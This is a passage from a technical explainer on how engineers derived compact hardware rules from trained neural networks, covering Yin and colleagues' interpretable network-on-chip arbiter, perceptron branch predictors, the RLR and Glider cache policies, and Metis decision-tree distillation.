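Sending the oldest message first corrects this, provided that age is measured from when the message entered the network, which engineers call global age. *Age-Based Packet Arbitration in Large-Radix k-ary n-cubes* (Abts and Weisser, 2007) describes a version of this method in the routers of Cray XT supercomputers. On 2,048 processors, it raised the data rate of one communication-heavy benchmark by 37% over round-robin.

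Tracking message age took considerable bookkeeping. Each message carried an 11-bit age field. When a message arrived, the router added a fixed amount to its age and subtracted the current clock reading. When the message was ready to leave, the router added the new clock reading. The clock counted only to 255 before starting again, so the router also had to label messages by the period in which they arrived and count how many from each period were still waiting. Sometimes it had to fall back on round-robin until the old messages had left.

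The Cray routers connected separate chips. An arbiter inside a chip has about a nanosecond for each decision and very little space, so Yin and colleagues considered global age impractical there. A router can easily measure local age, the number of cycles a message has waited at that router. First-come-first-served arbitration uses only this number, so it treats a message that has crossed the whole chip the same as one that has just entered the network.

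### Training a network to find the oldest message

Yin and colleagues trained their network by Q-learning, in which the action was to choose an input buffer. Whenever messages competed for an output port in the simulated chip, the router gave the network a list of measurements for all of them, and the network returned a Q-value, or estimate of long-run reward, for each buffer. The router then sent the message with the highest Q-value, except that during training it occasionally chose at random to explore alternatives. Every port of every router used the same set of weights.

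The reward was a fixed positive number if the router chose the message with the greatest global age, and zero otherwise. A simulator can easily record when each message set out, so training could use global age even though the finished arbiter could not. Global age was not among the network's inputs, so training favoured weights that identified the oldest message from measurements that were easier to obtain.

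Training hardly converged with two other rewards that seemed closer to what a chip designer wants. One rose as the average delay of all messages fell, and the other measured the share of the chip network's links in use. According to Yin and colleagues, the global-age reward worked because it was immediate and tied to one decision, whereas average delay and link use depend on everything happening on the chip. A reward based only on the delay of completed messages was worse still, because the neural network could score well by sending new messages through quickly while old ones waited indefinitely.

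### Two rules from small networks

The first trial used a 4×4 mesh with random traffic. Each router had five input ports with three buffers each, and the network received four measurements for the message in each buffer:

- payload size, the length of the message
- local age
- distance, the number of hops (moves from one router to the next) between its source and its destination
- hop count, the number of hops it had already made

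This gave 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 inputs, which fed a single layer of 15 hidden units. Yin and colleagues drew a heat map of the average absolute weights, with one square per input. The rows for local age and hop count were the darkest. Payload size mattered for some hidden units, and distance had little weight in any of them.

Both dark rows made sense to people who knew the field. A message that has waited a long time is probably blocking others, and one that has made many hops has suffered a long delay. A heat map of absolute weights can mislead when positive and negative paths cancel, so this agreement with domain knowledge was an important part of interpreting it. The map did not provide a formula, so Yin and colleagues wrote one using operations that are simple to build in hardware. For the 4×4 mesh, the router shifts local age and hop count by one binary place each and adds the results to get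 a message's priority. A one-place shift doubles or halves a binary number and needs only a different arrangement of wires.

They then trained another network on an 8×8 mesh. Hop count now carried more weight than local age, and the rule became:

priority = local age + 4 × hop count

This amounts to estimating global age by assuming that every earlier hop took four cycles. On a bigger mesh, the time spent at the current router is a smaller part of the journey, so it makes sense for hop count to matter more.

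Suppose message A has waited 4 cycles and made 1 hop, while message B has waited 3 cycles and made 6 hops. First-come-first-served arbitration sends A first. Under the 8×8 rule, A's priority is 4 + 4 = 8 and B's is 3 + 24 = 27, so B goes first. The 4×4 rule also puts B first. B has very likely been in the network longer, and both rules can reflect that without a global clock.

On the 4×4 mesh, the rule closed much of the gap in average message delay between first-come-first-served and global age. That gap was far larger on the 8×8 mesh, where first-come-first-served had 21.8 times the average delay of global age, and both the neural network and the simple rule came close to global age. These results apply only to random traffic, and Yin and colleagues note that other traffic patterns may need other rules.

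### Reading 23,000 weights

The main study used a simulated processor with 64 GPU compute units on an 8×8 mesh, along with caches, memory controllers and four clusters of CPU cores. Its messages fell into seven classes, each with a separate buffer at every port. The largest router had six input ports, one of them for memory, so it had 42 buffers.

Each message now had 12 input values. Four were the measurements from the small trials, and two more were the number of requests the message's source still had outstanding and the time since the previous message arrived at the same buffer. The other six were yes-or-no inputs for the type of message (request, response or coherence) and the type of destination (core, cache or memory). Coherence messages keep copies of data in different caches consistent. The neural network had 42 × 12 = 504 inputs, 42 hidden units with sigmoid activations, and 42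 outputs, one for each buffer. It therefore had 504 × 42 + 42 × 42 = 22,932 weights, excluding biases.

Yin and colleagues scaled each input to between 0 and 1 because a message that had waited a very long time could otherwise dominate a hidden unit's sum and make training unstable. The scaling also removed the problem of comparing weights on quantities measured in different units.

The engineers based their rule on the heat map of a network trained on traffic from a single graph search program, Bfs. Local age and hop count again had large weights, but the pattern now varied from buffer to buffer. Three message classes stood out at each port: GPU coherence messages, responses from memory and responses from the GPU's second-level cache. The engineers could see why these might deserve priority, since a compute unit often has to stop until such a message arrives.

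This time Yin and colleagues also read the signs of the weights. The weights on hop count were positive for the north and south ports and negative for the west and east ports. The direction of an effect also depends on the outgoing weights, so they checked the output layer, whose weights were mostly positive. They concluded, to their surprise, that the arbiter should favour messages with many hops when they arrive from the north or south, and messages with few hops when they arrive from the west or east.

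Their final algorithm calculates a priority for the message in each buffer:

1. If the message has waited more than 24 cycles, its priority is the number of cycles it has waited, up to a maximum of 31.
2. Otherwise, its priority starts as its hop count if it came from the core, memory, north or south, and as 15 minus its hop count if it came from the west or east.
3. If a message in step 2 is a coherence message or a GPU response, the router doubles its priority.

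The router sends the message with the highest priority. Some examples show how the steps interact:

| Type of message | Input port | Hops made | Cycles waited | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | North | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Coherence | North | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Request | West | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Coherence | West | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| Request | North | 6 | 27 | 27 |
| Coherence | West | 1 | 5 | 28 |

Yin and colleagues explain step 1 as always putting the oldest message first once any message has waited past the threshold, but the algorithm as printed is slightly weaker. In the table, the request that has waited 27 cycles ranks below a coherence message that has waited only 5. Step 3 can't produce a priority above 30, though, so a message whose counter has reached 31 outranks every message still below the threshold.

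Engineers chose the constants 24 and 15 to keep the circuit simple, rather than deriving them from the weights. Any five-bit number of 24 or more begins with two ones, so a single AND gate can test the threshold. Subtracting a four-bit hop count from 15 only requires inverting its bits.

Yin and colleagues summarize their method in five steps. First, they select the features with large positive or negative weights. Second, they compare those weights and use domain knowledge to judge how important each feature is. Third, they derive one or more candidate algorithms, and fourth, they convert these into logic that fits the hardware. Fifth, they repeat the third and fourth steps until the result is good enough. People carried out all five steps, and in 2020 there was no established way to turn a trained network into a circuit automatically. Yin later helped develop an automatic method with Zhou,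 Wang and colleagues, described in *Distilling Arbitration Logic from Traces using Machine Learning*. They trained decision trees to copy an arbiter network, and argued that manual conversion "quickly becomes intractable" as networks get more complicated.

### Speed and cost of the rule

To test the arbiter, Yin and colleagues simulated nine traffic-heavy programs, running four copies of one program at a time, one in each quarter of the chip. They used statistical models that imitated each program's messages, including which ones had to wait for others, so they could measure how long the whole program took as well as its messages. They compared the arbiter with four practical ones. Two were round-robin and first-come-first-served. Another was iSLIP, a more elaborate form of round-robin that makes several passes to find assignments that don't conflict. The last was ProbDist, designed by Lee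 and colleagues, which chooses at random but gives much better odds to messages from farther away.

| Arbiter | Reduction in average execution time with the new rule | Reduction for the slowest copy |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| iSLIP | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| First-come-first-served | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| ProbDist | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The rule performed about as well as the full neural network and global-age arbitration, neither of which a real router could use. In a few cases it did better than global age. Yin and colleagues think this is partly because global age treats all message types alike, so an old request can hold up a response that a compute unit needs. When they ran four different programs together, the rule again did well if at least two of them sent a lot of traffic. When all four sent little traffic, the choice of arbiter hardly mattered.

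The rule came from the weights of a network trained on Bfs, but it also worked on the other programs. This suggests that the rule is not specific to Bfs, though all nine programs ran on the same simulated chip.

The hardware costs show why they needed a rule at all. They estimated the size and speed of each circuit for a six-port router, using design software for a 32-nanometre manufacturing process:

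| | Neural network | Round-robin | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (nanoseconds) | 8.17 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Area (square millimetres) | 1.2344 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 |
| Power (milliwatts) | 63.67 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

At 1 gigahertz, where a cycle lasts 1 nanosecond, the neural network would take more than eight cycles to make a decision, even with its weights rounded to eight bits and many of its calculations running in parallel. The rule takes 1.10 nanoseconds, which is also slightly more than a cycle, but 0.18 of that is spent calculating priorities, which the router can do during other work. Picking the highest priority takes the remaining 0.92 nanoseconds. The rule needs about 1/280 of the neural network's area, but nearly four times the area of a round-robin arbiter.

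Designers can also look for a compact policy without reading a trained network. *ArchAgent* (2026) uses language models to write policies directly as program code for a related problem, deciding which data a cache should discard. According to *CacheFit* (2026), however, language models tend to make such code larger and more tangled. CacheFit's own search rejects policies that are too slow or reduces them to simpler rules.

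### How much of the rule came from the weights

The simulations show that the rule works. It is harder to establish whether reading the weights made it work, and the answer varies between parts of the rule.

The choice of local age and hop count largely reflects the reward. Training rewarded the network for finding the message with the greatest global age, which is the time spent at the current router plus the time spent getting there. Local age is the first part, and hop count is an obvious stand-in for the second. Lee and colleagues had already made this argument in 2010, splitting a message's travel time into a part that depends on its size and a part proportional to the number of hops, since each hop adds a router delay, a wire delay and some queueing. The Cray routers described by Abts and Weisser similarly added a fixed amount per hop to the time a message had spent waiting. The 8×8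 rule has nearly the same form, except that the Cray routers counted waiting time over the whole journey. The heat maps therefore showed the right features, but arbiter designers could have named them in advance.

Yin and colleagues found the same features without looking at any weights. They trained networks on one feature at a time, and the one using local age did best. They then paired local age with each of the other features, and hop count was the best partner. Adding a third feature didn't improve performance further. This agreement made them more confident in the heat map, but they point out that an architect can't tell from a list of features how to combine them or when each one matters.

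The result may seem to conflict with the final algorithm, which also uses a message's input port and type. They tested both by removing them from the rule:

| Information removed from the rule | Average increase in execution time | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Input port | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| Message type | 1.2% | 5.1% |

The likely explanation is that the network received the port and message class whichever features the engineers selected. Every buffer had its own inputs and belonged to one port and one class of messages. A network given only local age and hop count could therefore still learn different weights for a response from the north and a request from the west. Reading the weights in the heat map revealed those differences, which the feature-by-feature experiment could not.

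Most of the rule's advantage over ProbDist, the best existing arbiter, comes from using hop count differently on different ports. ProbDist was about 3% slower than the full rule, and the rule without port information was 2.2% slower.

### The unexplained asymmetry between ports

The treatment of west and east ports is the most surprising and least well understood part of the rule. Yin and colleagues suspected that it was related to X-Y routing, in which a message travels east or west to its destination's column before turning north or south, but they did not work out the connection.

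The engineers' reading of the signs also doesn't account for the hidden units that the network's 42 outputs share. Because of this sharing, raising one input can change the Q-values of all the competing messages at once. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of +2 on the hop count of a message from the north, and its output weights are +1 for that message and +3 for a rival from the west. If the activation function has a slope of 1, the path weights are +2 and +6. Every weight is positive, but each extra hop raises the northern message's Q-value by 2 and the western message's by 6, so the northern message becomes less likely to go first. The effect on the arbiter's choice depends on the difference between the path weights, which an average over the hidden layer doesn't show. The mostly positive output weights make the engineers' interpretation plausible but don't prove it.

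Their removal test supports using the port in some way, but the rule's arithmetic allows more than one explanation. An ordinary message from the west has a priority of 15 minus its hop count, and one from the north has a priority equal to its hop count. The message from the west goes first unless the two hop counts add up to at least 15. With X-Y routing on an 8×8 mesh, a message still travelling west or east has made at most about seven hops. Much of the traffic also stayed within a 4×4 quarter of the chip, where routes are shorter. In practice, the rule usually sends messages from the west and east ahead of similar messages from the north and south, whatever their exact hop counts.

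This may be where the improvement comes from. Abts and Weisser had found that favouring messages on the first leg of their route could help. The Cray network had three dimensions, which messages crossed in the order x, y, z. Adding 3 to a message's age for each hop in x, 2 for each hop in y and 1 for each hop in z, instead of 1 for every hop, reduced average delay from 6,771 to 5,007 nanoseconds at the best clock setting. Abts and Weisser reasoned that a message still travelling in the x dimension probably had farther to go.

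In both earlier designs, however, more hops always improve a message's odds. In the Cray routers, each hop makes a message older in every dimension. In the design of Lee and colleagues, a message's weight doubles with each hop east or west and triples or quadruples with each hop north or south. The north-south increase is larger because, under X-Y routing, more streams of traffic merge and compete on those links.

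The published test removes the whole port condition, which changes both the priority of the west and east ports and the preference for fewer hops. Giving all ordinary messages from those ports the same fixed priority, say 12, would help separate the two explanations. If the arbiter performed just as well, the advantage would come from letting those ports go first, but if it did worse, the preference for fewer hops would also matter.

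### What the engineers changed or added

The final rule leaves out some of what the heat maps showed. Local age had large weights in every heat map and was the best single feature in the separate experiment, yet the algorithm ignores it until a message has waited more than 24 cycles. Until then, two messages with the same port, type and hop count have the same priority, even if one has waited 2 cycles and the other 20. The engineers accepted this to simplify the circuit, and the simulations suggest that it reduced performance very little.

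Yin and colleagues also had to prevent starvation, in which a message waits forever because others keep overtaking it. Lee and colleagues had warned that using hop count creates this danger, since a message with a low hop count can keep losing to a constant stream of newly injected messages with higher priority. The danger is acute for messages entering the network at the core port, which have made almost no hops and so have a priority close to 0 until they reach the waiting threshold. Yin and colleagues report that some of their early designs placed the check on local age inside the other conditions and caused livelock, a state in which the network stays busy but some messages make no progress. They fixed this by moving the check to the top. Nothing visible in the weights showed that this was necessary, and they list such hidden requirements among the limits of their approach.

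Before drawing a heat map, the engineers also chose the candidate measurements, decided how to encode them, tried several rewards and tuned the training settings. Many of the networks they trained had similar accuracy, and they picked one of the simplest, partly because it would be easier to interpret. That was reasonable because they wanted a rule, but the other networks may have used different weights or combined the inputs in different ways. A strong test of the port asymmetry would be to train the same network from several random starting points and check whether the weights on hop count had the same signs each time.

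The case is convincing evidence that engineers can extract a useful design rule from a network's weights. They examined a network of nearly 23,000 weights, noticed a pattern they had not expected, and built a rule that performed about as well as the network in simulation while using a tiny fraction of the resources. A single case cannot show how often this approach succeeds, however. Yin and colleagues chose arbitration partly because it was simple to define and they hoped it would be tractable. They also had advantages that many projects lack: meaningful input names, one hidden layer, a fast way to test candidate rules, and an ideal policy to aim for. There was no comparison group, so a second team with the same simulator and the same knowledge of global age, but no neural network, might have produced an equally good arbiter, or it might have missed the difference between the ports.

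## Caches, branch predictors and video streaming

Engineers have drawn design ideas from several other learned policies in computing, though not always by reading the weights. Some looked at which earlier inputs a network was using, some removed information to see what stopped working, and some trained a simpler model to copy the network. The oldest case is also the easiest to read, because the network has no hidden layer.

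### One weight for each past branch

A branch is a point in a program where the processor either jumps to another instruction or continues to the next one. Modern processors work on many instructions at once, so they predict which way each branch will go and discard the work if the prediction is wrong.

Around 2000, most branch predictors kept tables of small counters. In a well-known design called gshare, the outcomes of recent branches help select a counter that records which way the current branch usually goes after those outcomes. Each extra outcome doubles the number of possible histories. Even with 512 kilobytes of memory, gshare worked best with a history of only 18 branches.

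In 2001, Jiménez and Lin, in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons*, replaced the counters with perceptrons, each of which computes:

y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the i-th most recent branch was taken and −1 if it was not. The processor predicts "taken" if y is zero or more. Once the true outcome t (also 1 or −1) is known, the processor adds t·xᵢ to each weight, but only if the prediction was wrong or y was close to zero. An update therefore raises a weight by one when the past branch and the current one agree, and lowers it by one when they disagree. Each extra branch of history adds only one weight per perceptron, so histories could grow to 62 branches.

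Each weight is close to a running tally of agreement, and Jiménez and Lin list the weights' readability among the design's advantages. Suppose w₀ is 2 and the weights on the last three branches are 30, −1 and −12. The current branch usually goes the same way as the latest one, has little to do with the second, and tends to go the opposite way from the third. If all three were taken, y is 2 + 30 − 1 − 12 = 19 and the prediction is "taken". A reader can compare the weights directly because every input is 1 or −1 and there are no outgoing weights.

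Two of the usual problems with reading weights remain. If two past branches always go the same way, their weights receive identical updates, so their combined effect is split between the two weights. An important branch can also have a small weight. Suppose the current branch is taken only when exactly one of the previous two was taken. Across the four possible cases, each previous branch agrees with the current one half the time, so both weights stay near zero, even though the two branches together determine the outcome. A perceptron can't learn this pattern because no weighted sum separates the taken cases from the others. The perceptron beat gshare on the benchmark programs where most branches had simpler, "linearly separable" patterns, and gshare won on all but one of the rest.

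Jiménez and Lin also used the weights to measure how far back in the branch history each branch's strongest correlations lay. They trained a perceptron for each branch, picked out its three largest weights, and recorded the distance of the furthest one. The perceptron's advantage over gshare generally grew with that distance.

An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system, also supported the conclusion that the perceptron's advantage came from its longer history. When both predictors had 512 kilobytes of memory and only 18 branches of history, the perceptron did worse, mispredicting 5.35% of branches compared with 4.83% for gshare. In a separate test with 8 megabytes, far more than a real predictor could have, gshare did best with 18 branches of history and mispredicted 5.20%. The perceptron kept improving up to 62 branches, the longest history tested, where it mispredicted 4.64%.

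Designers learned from the perceptron predictor to use much longer branch histories. They did not need to replace the perceptron with a rule, because it was already simple enough to build and its weights kept changing as the program ran. The main obstacle was speed. Jiménez and Lin estimated that a large version would need up to two clock cycles per prediction on a 700-megahertz chip, and Jiménez published a faster design in 2003. Seznec (2019), in slides on the field's history, called the original predictor "a UFO", but *Applying Deep Learning to the Cache Replacement Problem* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes Seznec's own designs from 2005 to 2011 as among those inspired by its long histories. The paper also reports that commercial branch predictors had used perceptrons.

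### Choosing what a cache should discard

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from a larger, slower one. It stores data in fixed-size blocks called lines. When there is no room for a new line, the cache evicts an old one. The standard policy is least recently used (LRU), which evicts the line that has gone unused the longest.

LRU can fail badly on a simple loop. Suppose a cache has room for three lines and a program reads A, B, C and D over and over. When D arrives, LRU evicts A, which the program reads next. Loading A then evicts B just before the program reads it, and the pattern continues, so every read is a miss.

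In 1966, Laszlo Belady described the best possible policy, which is to evict the line whose next use is furthest in the future. In the example, Belady's policy evicts C when D arrives, since the program will read A and B before C. Those two reads are hits, C misses and replaces B, and the next two reads are hits again. Two out of three reads are now hits. A real cache can't use this policy because it depends on future reads, but a simulator can apply it to a recording of a program that has already run. This gives engineers an ideal to aim for, as global age did for the arbiter.

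### RLR, a rule from another heat map

Subhash Sethumurugan and Jieming Yin, who had both worked on the arbiter, worked with John Sartori to apply a similar method to the last-level cache, the final cache before main memory. Their 2021 paper, *Designing a Cost-Effective Cache Replacement Policy using Machine Learning*, introduced the Reinforcement Learned Replacement (RLR) policy.

They decided at the outset not to use one valuable input, the program counter, which is the address of the instruction requesting the data. Passages from the paper in *RLR (HPCA 21) 论文阅读*, a blogger's reading notes, explain why. Policies that used the program counter, such as Hawkeye and SHiP, beat LRU and another simple policy, DRRIP, on almost all benchmarks, but it is not normally available at the last-level cache. Sending it there would mean widening data paths, changing every level of cache, adding storage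 to several queues in the processor, and verifying all the changes.

The engineers trained a Q-learning network to choose which line to evict and drew a heat map of its weights, with one row for each feature and one column for each benchmark program. Sethumurugan (2023), in *Advancing architecture optimizations with Bespoke Analysis and Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the RLR work, names five features with large weights in at least three programs:

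- the preuse distance of the current request, which looks back to the previous use of the same data
- the preuse distance of each stored line
- the type of the last access to the line
- the number of hits on the line since it entered the cache
- recency, the line's place in the order of last use

Looking for features that recurred across programs was a useful safeguard, which the arbiter's final heat map had lacked.

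Preuse distance, the gap between a line's last two uses, is the most informative of the five for a designer. Belady's policy depends on the reuse distance, the gap until the line's next use. The cache can't measure that in advance, but it can measure the preuse distance. Sethumurugan plotted the difference between the two for lines that the program used again. If the two are usually similar, a line whose last gap was 20 accesses will probably be used again about 20 accesses after its latest use.

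A map of weight magnitudes doesn't show whether a line with many hits should be kept or evicted. Sethumurugan therefore also recorded data on the lines the trained network evicted, including their average age for each type of access, how many hits they had received and how recently the program had used them. The insight behind RLR came from the weights, and these records served as a check.

The finished policy calculates a priority for each cache line from a short, fixed flowchart. One number in the flowchart, an estimate of the reuse distance, adapts as the program runs. Whenever the program requests data that is already in the cache, a small circuit updates the estimate using the age of that line.

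RLR outperformed LRU and DRRIP on most of the benchmarks, with low hardware overhead. Beating those two is a modest standard, because the policies with access to the program counter also beat them. Sethumurugan makes a stronger claim in the thesis abstract, that the policy meets or exceeds the state of the art. RLR's most distinctive advantage is that a chip maker could add it without changing the rest of the processor.

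### Glider and the scores inside a recurrent network

Shi and colleagues kept the program counter and started with a much larger network. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, on the series of load instructions that requested data from the cache. For each load, the network predicted whether Belady's policy would keep the data. On six test programs it was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for Hawkeye, which keeps a counter for each instruction.

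The network was far too large and slow for a chip, and Shi and colleagues didn't read its weights. They read its attention scores instead. An attention layer compares the network's current hidden state with each earlier one and gives the earlier states shares of influence that add up to 1:

share of step s = exp(f · m_s) / Σ exp(f · m_k)

Here m_s measures how well step s matches the current step, the sum covers all earlier steps, and f is a scaling factor. Shi and colleagues call these shares "attention weights", but the network calculates them separately for each input, so they are closer to activations than to learned weights.

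With f set to 1, the shares were nearly uniform and revealed little. Shi and colleagues raised f until a few earlier loads dominated. A larger f concentrates the shares even when the matches stay the same. If three earlier loads have matches of 2, 1 and 1, the best one gets 58% of the influence when f is 1 and 99% when f is 5. The concentrated shares are informative only because the network stayed accurate. On omnetpp, a network simulation program, accuracy was 85.2% with f at 1 and 85.0% with f at 5, so a few earlier loads were enough for good predictions.

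The influential loads stayed important as they moved further into the past, which suggested that their presence mattered more than their position. Shi and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the earlier loads, and accuracy fell only slightly. The insight behind their policy, Glider, therefore came from both the attention scores and this perturbation test.

They also traced some of what the LSTM had learned back to source code. In omnetpp, several parts of the program call the same function to schedule a message. Hawkeye was right about one load in that function only 53.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the LSTM. The attention scores for this load and three others pointed to a single earlier instruction, in one of the calling functions. Only messages scheduled from there were worth keeping in the cache, and Hawkeye had no way to tell which function had made the call.

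If order hardly matters, a recurrent network is unnecessary. Glider records the last five different load instructions as an unordered set. It keeps 16 small weights for each current instruction and adds up the five that correspond to the set. A sum of 60 or more gives the new cache line high priority, a negative sum gives it low priority, and anything in between gives it medium priority. For example, weights of 25, 18, 30, −5 and 4 add up to 72, so the line gets high priority. If one instruction in the set were different and its weight were −40 instead of 30, the sum would be 2 and the line would get medium priority.

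This linear model, trained on the same recordings as the LSTM, reached 81.2% accuracy and recovered most of the LSTM's gain over Hawkeye. It also learned in a single pass, while the LSTM needed 10 to 15. This matters because a chip can't store a long recording and train on it repeatedly.

In simulations of 33 programs, Glider reduced cache misses by 8.9% compared with LRU. Hawkeye and SHiP++, the top two policies in a 2017 competition, reduced them by 7.1% and 7.5%. Glider needs 61.6 kilobytes of storage for a 2-megabyte cache, about 3% of the cache's size. The LSTM would need about 5 megabytes, more than the size of the cache.

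Engineers can take a complete design rule from a network, as in RLR, or learn what input to give a simpler model, as in Glider. Nothing like the trained network remains in RLR, whereas Glider still learns its weights on the chip. An earlier perceptron design for caches had used an ordered history of three instructions. When Shi and colleagues lengthened an ordered history in their own linear model, accuracy stopped improving at about four instructions. Removing order and duplicates let a simple model benefit from a much longer history. Shi and colleagues credit Glider's success to this choice of input rather than to the perceptron, and stress that framing the problem and interpreting the LSTM required people who knew caches.

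### Copying a network into a decision tree

Distillation explains a neural network without examining its internals. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that network operators want to know how inputs lead to decisions rather than what each hidden unit responds to. The paper's system, Metis, turns a trained policy into a decision tree.

One of their test cases was Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of streaming video. Each chunk of video lasts a few seconds and is available at six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher bitrate looks better, but if the connection slows, the buffer of downloaded video may run out, which stops playback. Pensieve chooses the next chunk's bitrate based on measurements such as recent download speeds and the amount of video in the buffer.

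Fitting a tree to recordings of Pensieve's choices is not enough, because a small error by the tree changes the buffer and leads to situations that Pensieve would never have reached and the recordings don't cover. Metis therefore runs the tree, computes what Pensieve would have done wherever the tree has deviated from Pensieve's behavior, adds those choices to the training data and repeats the process.

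Some decisions also matter much more than others. A huge download with an almost empty buffer freezes the video, while a slightly large one with a comfortable buffer does little harm. Metis samples each situation s in proportion to:

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is Pensieve's estimated long-run reward from s, and the second term is the reward after the worst available action. If V is 10 and the worst action gives −30, the difference is 40. If V is 12 and the worst action gives 10, the difference is 2, so the first situation appears 20 times as often in the tree's training data. Meng and colleagues found that this weighting improved viewing quality on 73% of their network recordings.

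Trees for Pensieve could grow to 1,000 leaves, or final outcomes. Pruning them to 200 leaves reduced performance by less than 0.6%. The trees for Pensieve and AuTO, a system that schedules traffic in data centres, performed within 2% of the original networks and made decisions up to 27 times faster.

People can read the top of such a tree fairly easily. Pensieve's tree split first on the bitrate of the previous chunk, which earlier hand-written methods had not done. Lower down, it used buffer level and download speed, as those methods did. Because of this first split, Meng and colleagues rebuilt Pensieve so that the previous bitrate also fed directly into the output layer. The new network could represent the same functions as the old one, but it trained faster and scored 5.1% higher on average for viewing quality.

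Meng and colleagues printed only the top four layers of the policy's tree, and a yes-or-no tree with 200 leaves must be at least eight splits deep somewhere. The printed layers show which tests come first, but a reader can't work out every decision from them.

For RouteNet, which chooses routes across a whole network, Metis uses a form of ablation instead. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each link on each route, weakens the input by those numbers, and searches for the smallest set of links that leaves RouteNet's decisions nearly unchanged. The remaining links corresponded to choices that operators could explain, such as taking a shorter path or avoiding congestion. A link's total importance correlated with its traffic (0.81), which Meng and colleagues present as a sign that the results are reasonable. An operator could therefore have recovered much of the overall ranking of links by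 measuring traffic, though not the importance of a particular link to a particular route.

### Distilling an arbiter into logic

Zhou and colleagues applied distillation to the arbiter problem, which allows a closer comparison with weight reading. They again rewarded a network for choosing the message with the greatest global age. It scored one message at a time from just four measurements: local age, payload size, hop count and remaining distance.

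They then trained a linear model tree to copy the scores. Such a tree sorts each message with yes-or-no tests and applies a separate linear formula at each leaf. For example, a leaf for short waits might multiply hop count by 4, while a leaf for long waits might use only local age. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, such a tree can copy it with fewer splits than an ordinary decision tree, which gives a constant answer at each leaf. The training method favours formulas with few inputs, and the program rounds the remaining weights before converting the tree into logic gates.

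According to the abstract of the published paper, Zhou and colleagues obtained a circuit up to 282 times smaller than an array of multipliers that computed the network exactly, without a significant loss of performance. On the traffic used for training, average message delay was up to 64 times lower than with first-come-first-served arbitration. In a manuscript version, these figures are 581 and 91. All four figures are best cases, and the first-come-first-served baseline performs very badly on a congested mesh.

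The hand-made arbiter rule achieved a similar reduction in size, but the two reductions aren't comparable because the network it came from took far more inputs and scored all the messages at once.

### Weight reading compared with distillation

| System | What people examined | What they took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Branch predictor | Weights, then a shortened history | Use long histories |
| RLR | Weights, then records of evicted lines | A fixed priority rule |
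| Glider | Attention scores, then shuffled inputs | An unordered history for a linear predictor |
| Pensieve | A distilled tree | More emphasis on the previous bitrate |
| RouteNet | The effect of weakening parts of the input | The links that decide each route |
| Zhou and colleagues' arbiter | A distilled tree | A logic circuit |

In each case, the people who looked inside a network also ran an experiment to find out whether the pattern they saw mattered.

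Distillation takes less skilled labour than deriving rules by hand. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that deriving their arbiter by hand required considerable effort and creativity, and an engineer would have to repeat much of that work for a new chip, whereas a distillation program can be rerun on new data. People still have to choose the inputs and the reward, train the network and decide how large a tree they can accept, so only the extraction of the tree is automatic.

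The copy is also more likely to be faithful, because it is trained to match the network. Someone who writes a rule from a heat map can only check it by testing the finished rule. But the 2% figure for Metis measures performance, not how often the tree and the network agree. A faithful copy also reproduces the network's mistakes. Meng and colleagues noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose certain bitrates, and by adjusting the tree they improved average viewing quality by up to 4%. In that case, being able to read and edit the copy was more useful than an exact match.

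Weight reading and distillation into trees are most evenly matched in the insight they give. A heat map led engineers to the unexpected difference between ports in the arbiter, and a tree showed the importance of the previous bitrate. Zhou and colleagues could not have found the port difference by distilling their network into a tree, because the network never received the port as an input. Weight reading is also limited by the inputs that engineers choose.

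Distillation is usually the better starting point for a designer who wants a small circuit. Weight reading makes more sense when the network has one hidden layer and named inputs, and the designer hopes to learn a principle that applies to other chips. A tree with 200 leaves may take little compute to run but still make that principle hard to see.

### Rules and learned policies in 2025 and 2026

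The strongest argument for replacing a network with a rule has been speed, but its strength depends on how long the system can wait. Hardware predictors usually have nanoseconds. Software that manages a web cache has much longer, and *Cold-RL* (Gupta and Bhayani, 2025) runs the neural network itself inside NGINX, a widely used web server. When the cache is full, the policy samples the least recently used objects, gives the network six measurements of each, and receives a list of objects to evict, all within a time limit of microseconds. The measurements include age, hit count and the time between requests, which resemble features from the RLR heat map. Others, such as object size and the time needed to fetch the object again, matter more on the web than in a processor, where all cache lines are the same size.

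On chips, small models that continue to learn have become strong competitors to policies designed by people. *Machine Learning-Driven Intelligent Memory System Design*, an article from March 2026, presents three of them. Pythia uses reinforcement learning to fetch data before a program requests it, Hermes uses a perceptron to predict which requests will have to go to main memory, and Sibyl chooses where to place data in storage systems that combine fast and slow devices. All three significantly outperformed the best earlier human-designed policies and needed only a modest amount of extra hardware.

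A fixed rule has trouble matching this because programs differ and a single program can change its behaviour as it runs. RLR partly addresses this problem by updating its estimate of reuse distance. But Pythia, Hermes and Sibyl don't choose which lines to evict, so their success is only indirect evidence about RLR. Language models that write cache policies as code, as in ArchAgent and CacheFit, are more direct competitors, since they also produce a readable rule and don't need a trained network to start from.

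## Small recurrent and evolved controllers for robots

Path weights describe a network in which signals travel only from input to output. In a recurrent network, a signal can go around a loop any number of times, and each trip adds another product of weights to the sum. Suppose a unit with no activation function adds its input x to w times its own previous value. A constant input contributes x at the first step, wx more at the second, w²x more at the third, and so on. If w lies between −1 and 1, these contributions add up to x/(1 − w). A feedback weight of 0.5 therefore doubles the effect of the input, and a weight of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. With a weight of 1.1, which would have almost the same shade as 0.9 on a heat map, the unit's value grows without limit.

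### How one feedback weight creates a memory

An activation function prevents unlimited growth, and strong feedback then gives the unit a simple memory. Consider a single unit that updates itself by

h_{t+1} = s(w h_t + x)

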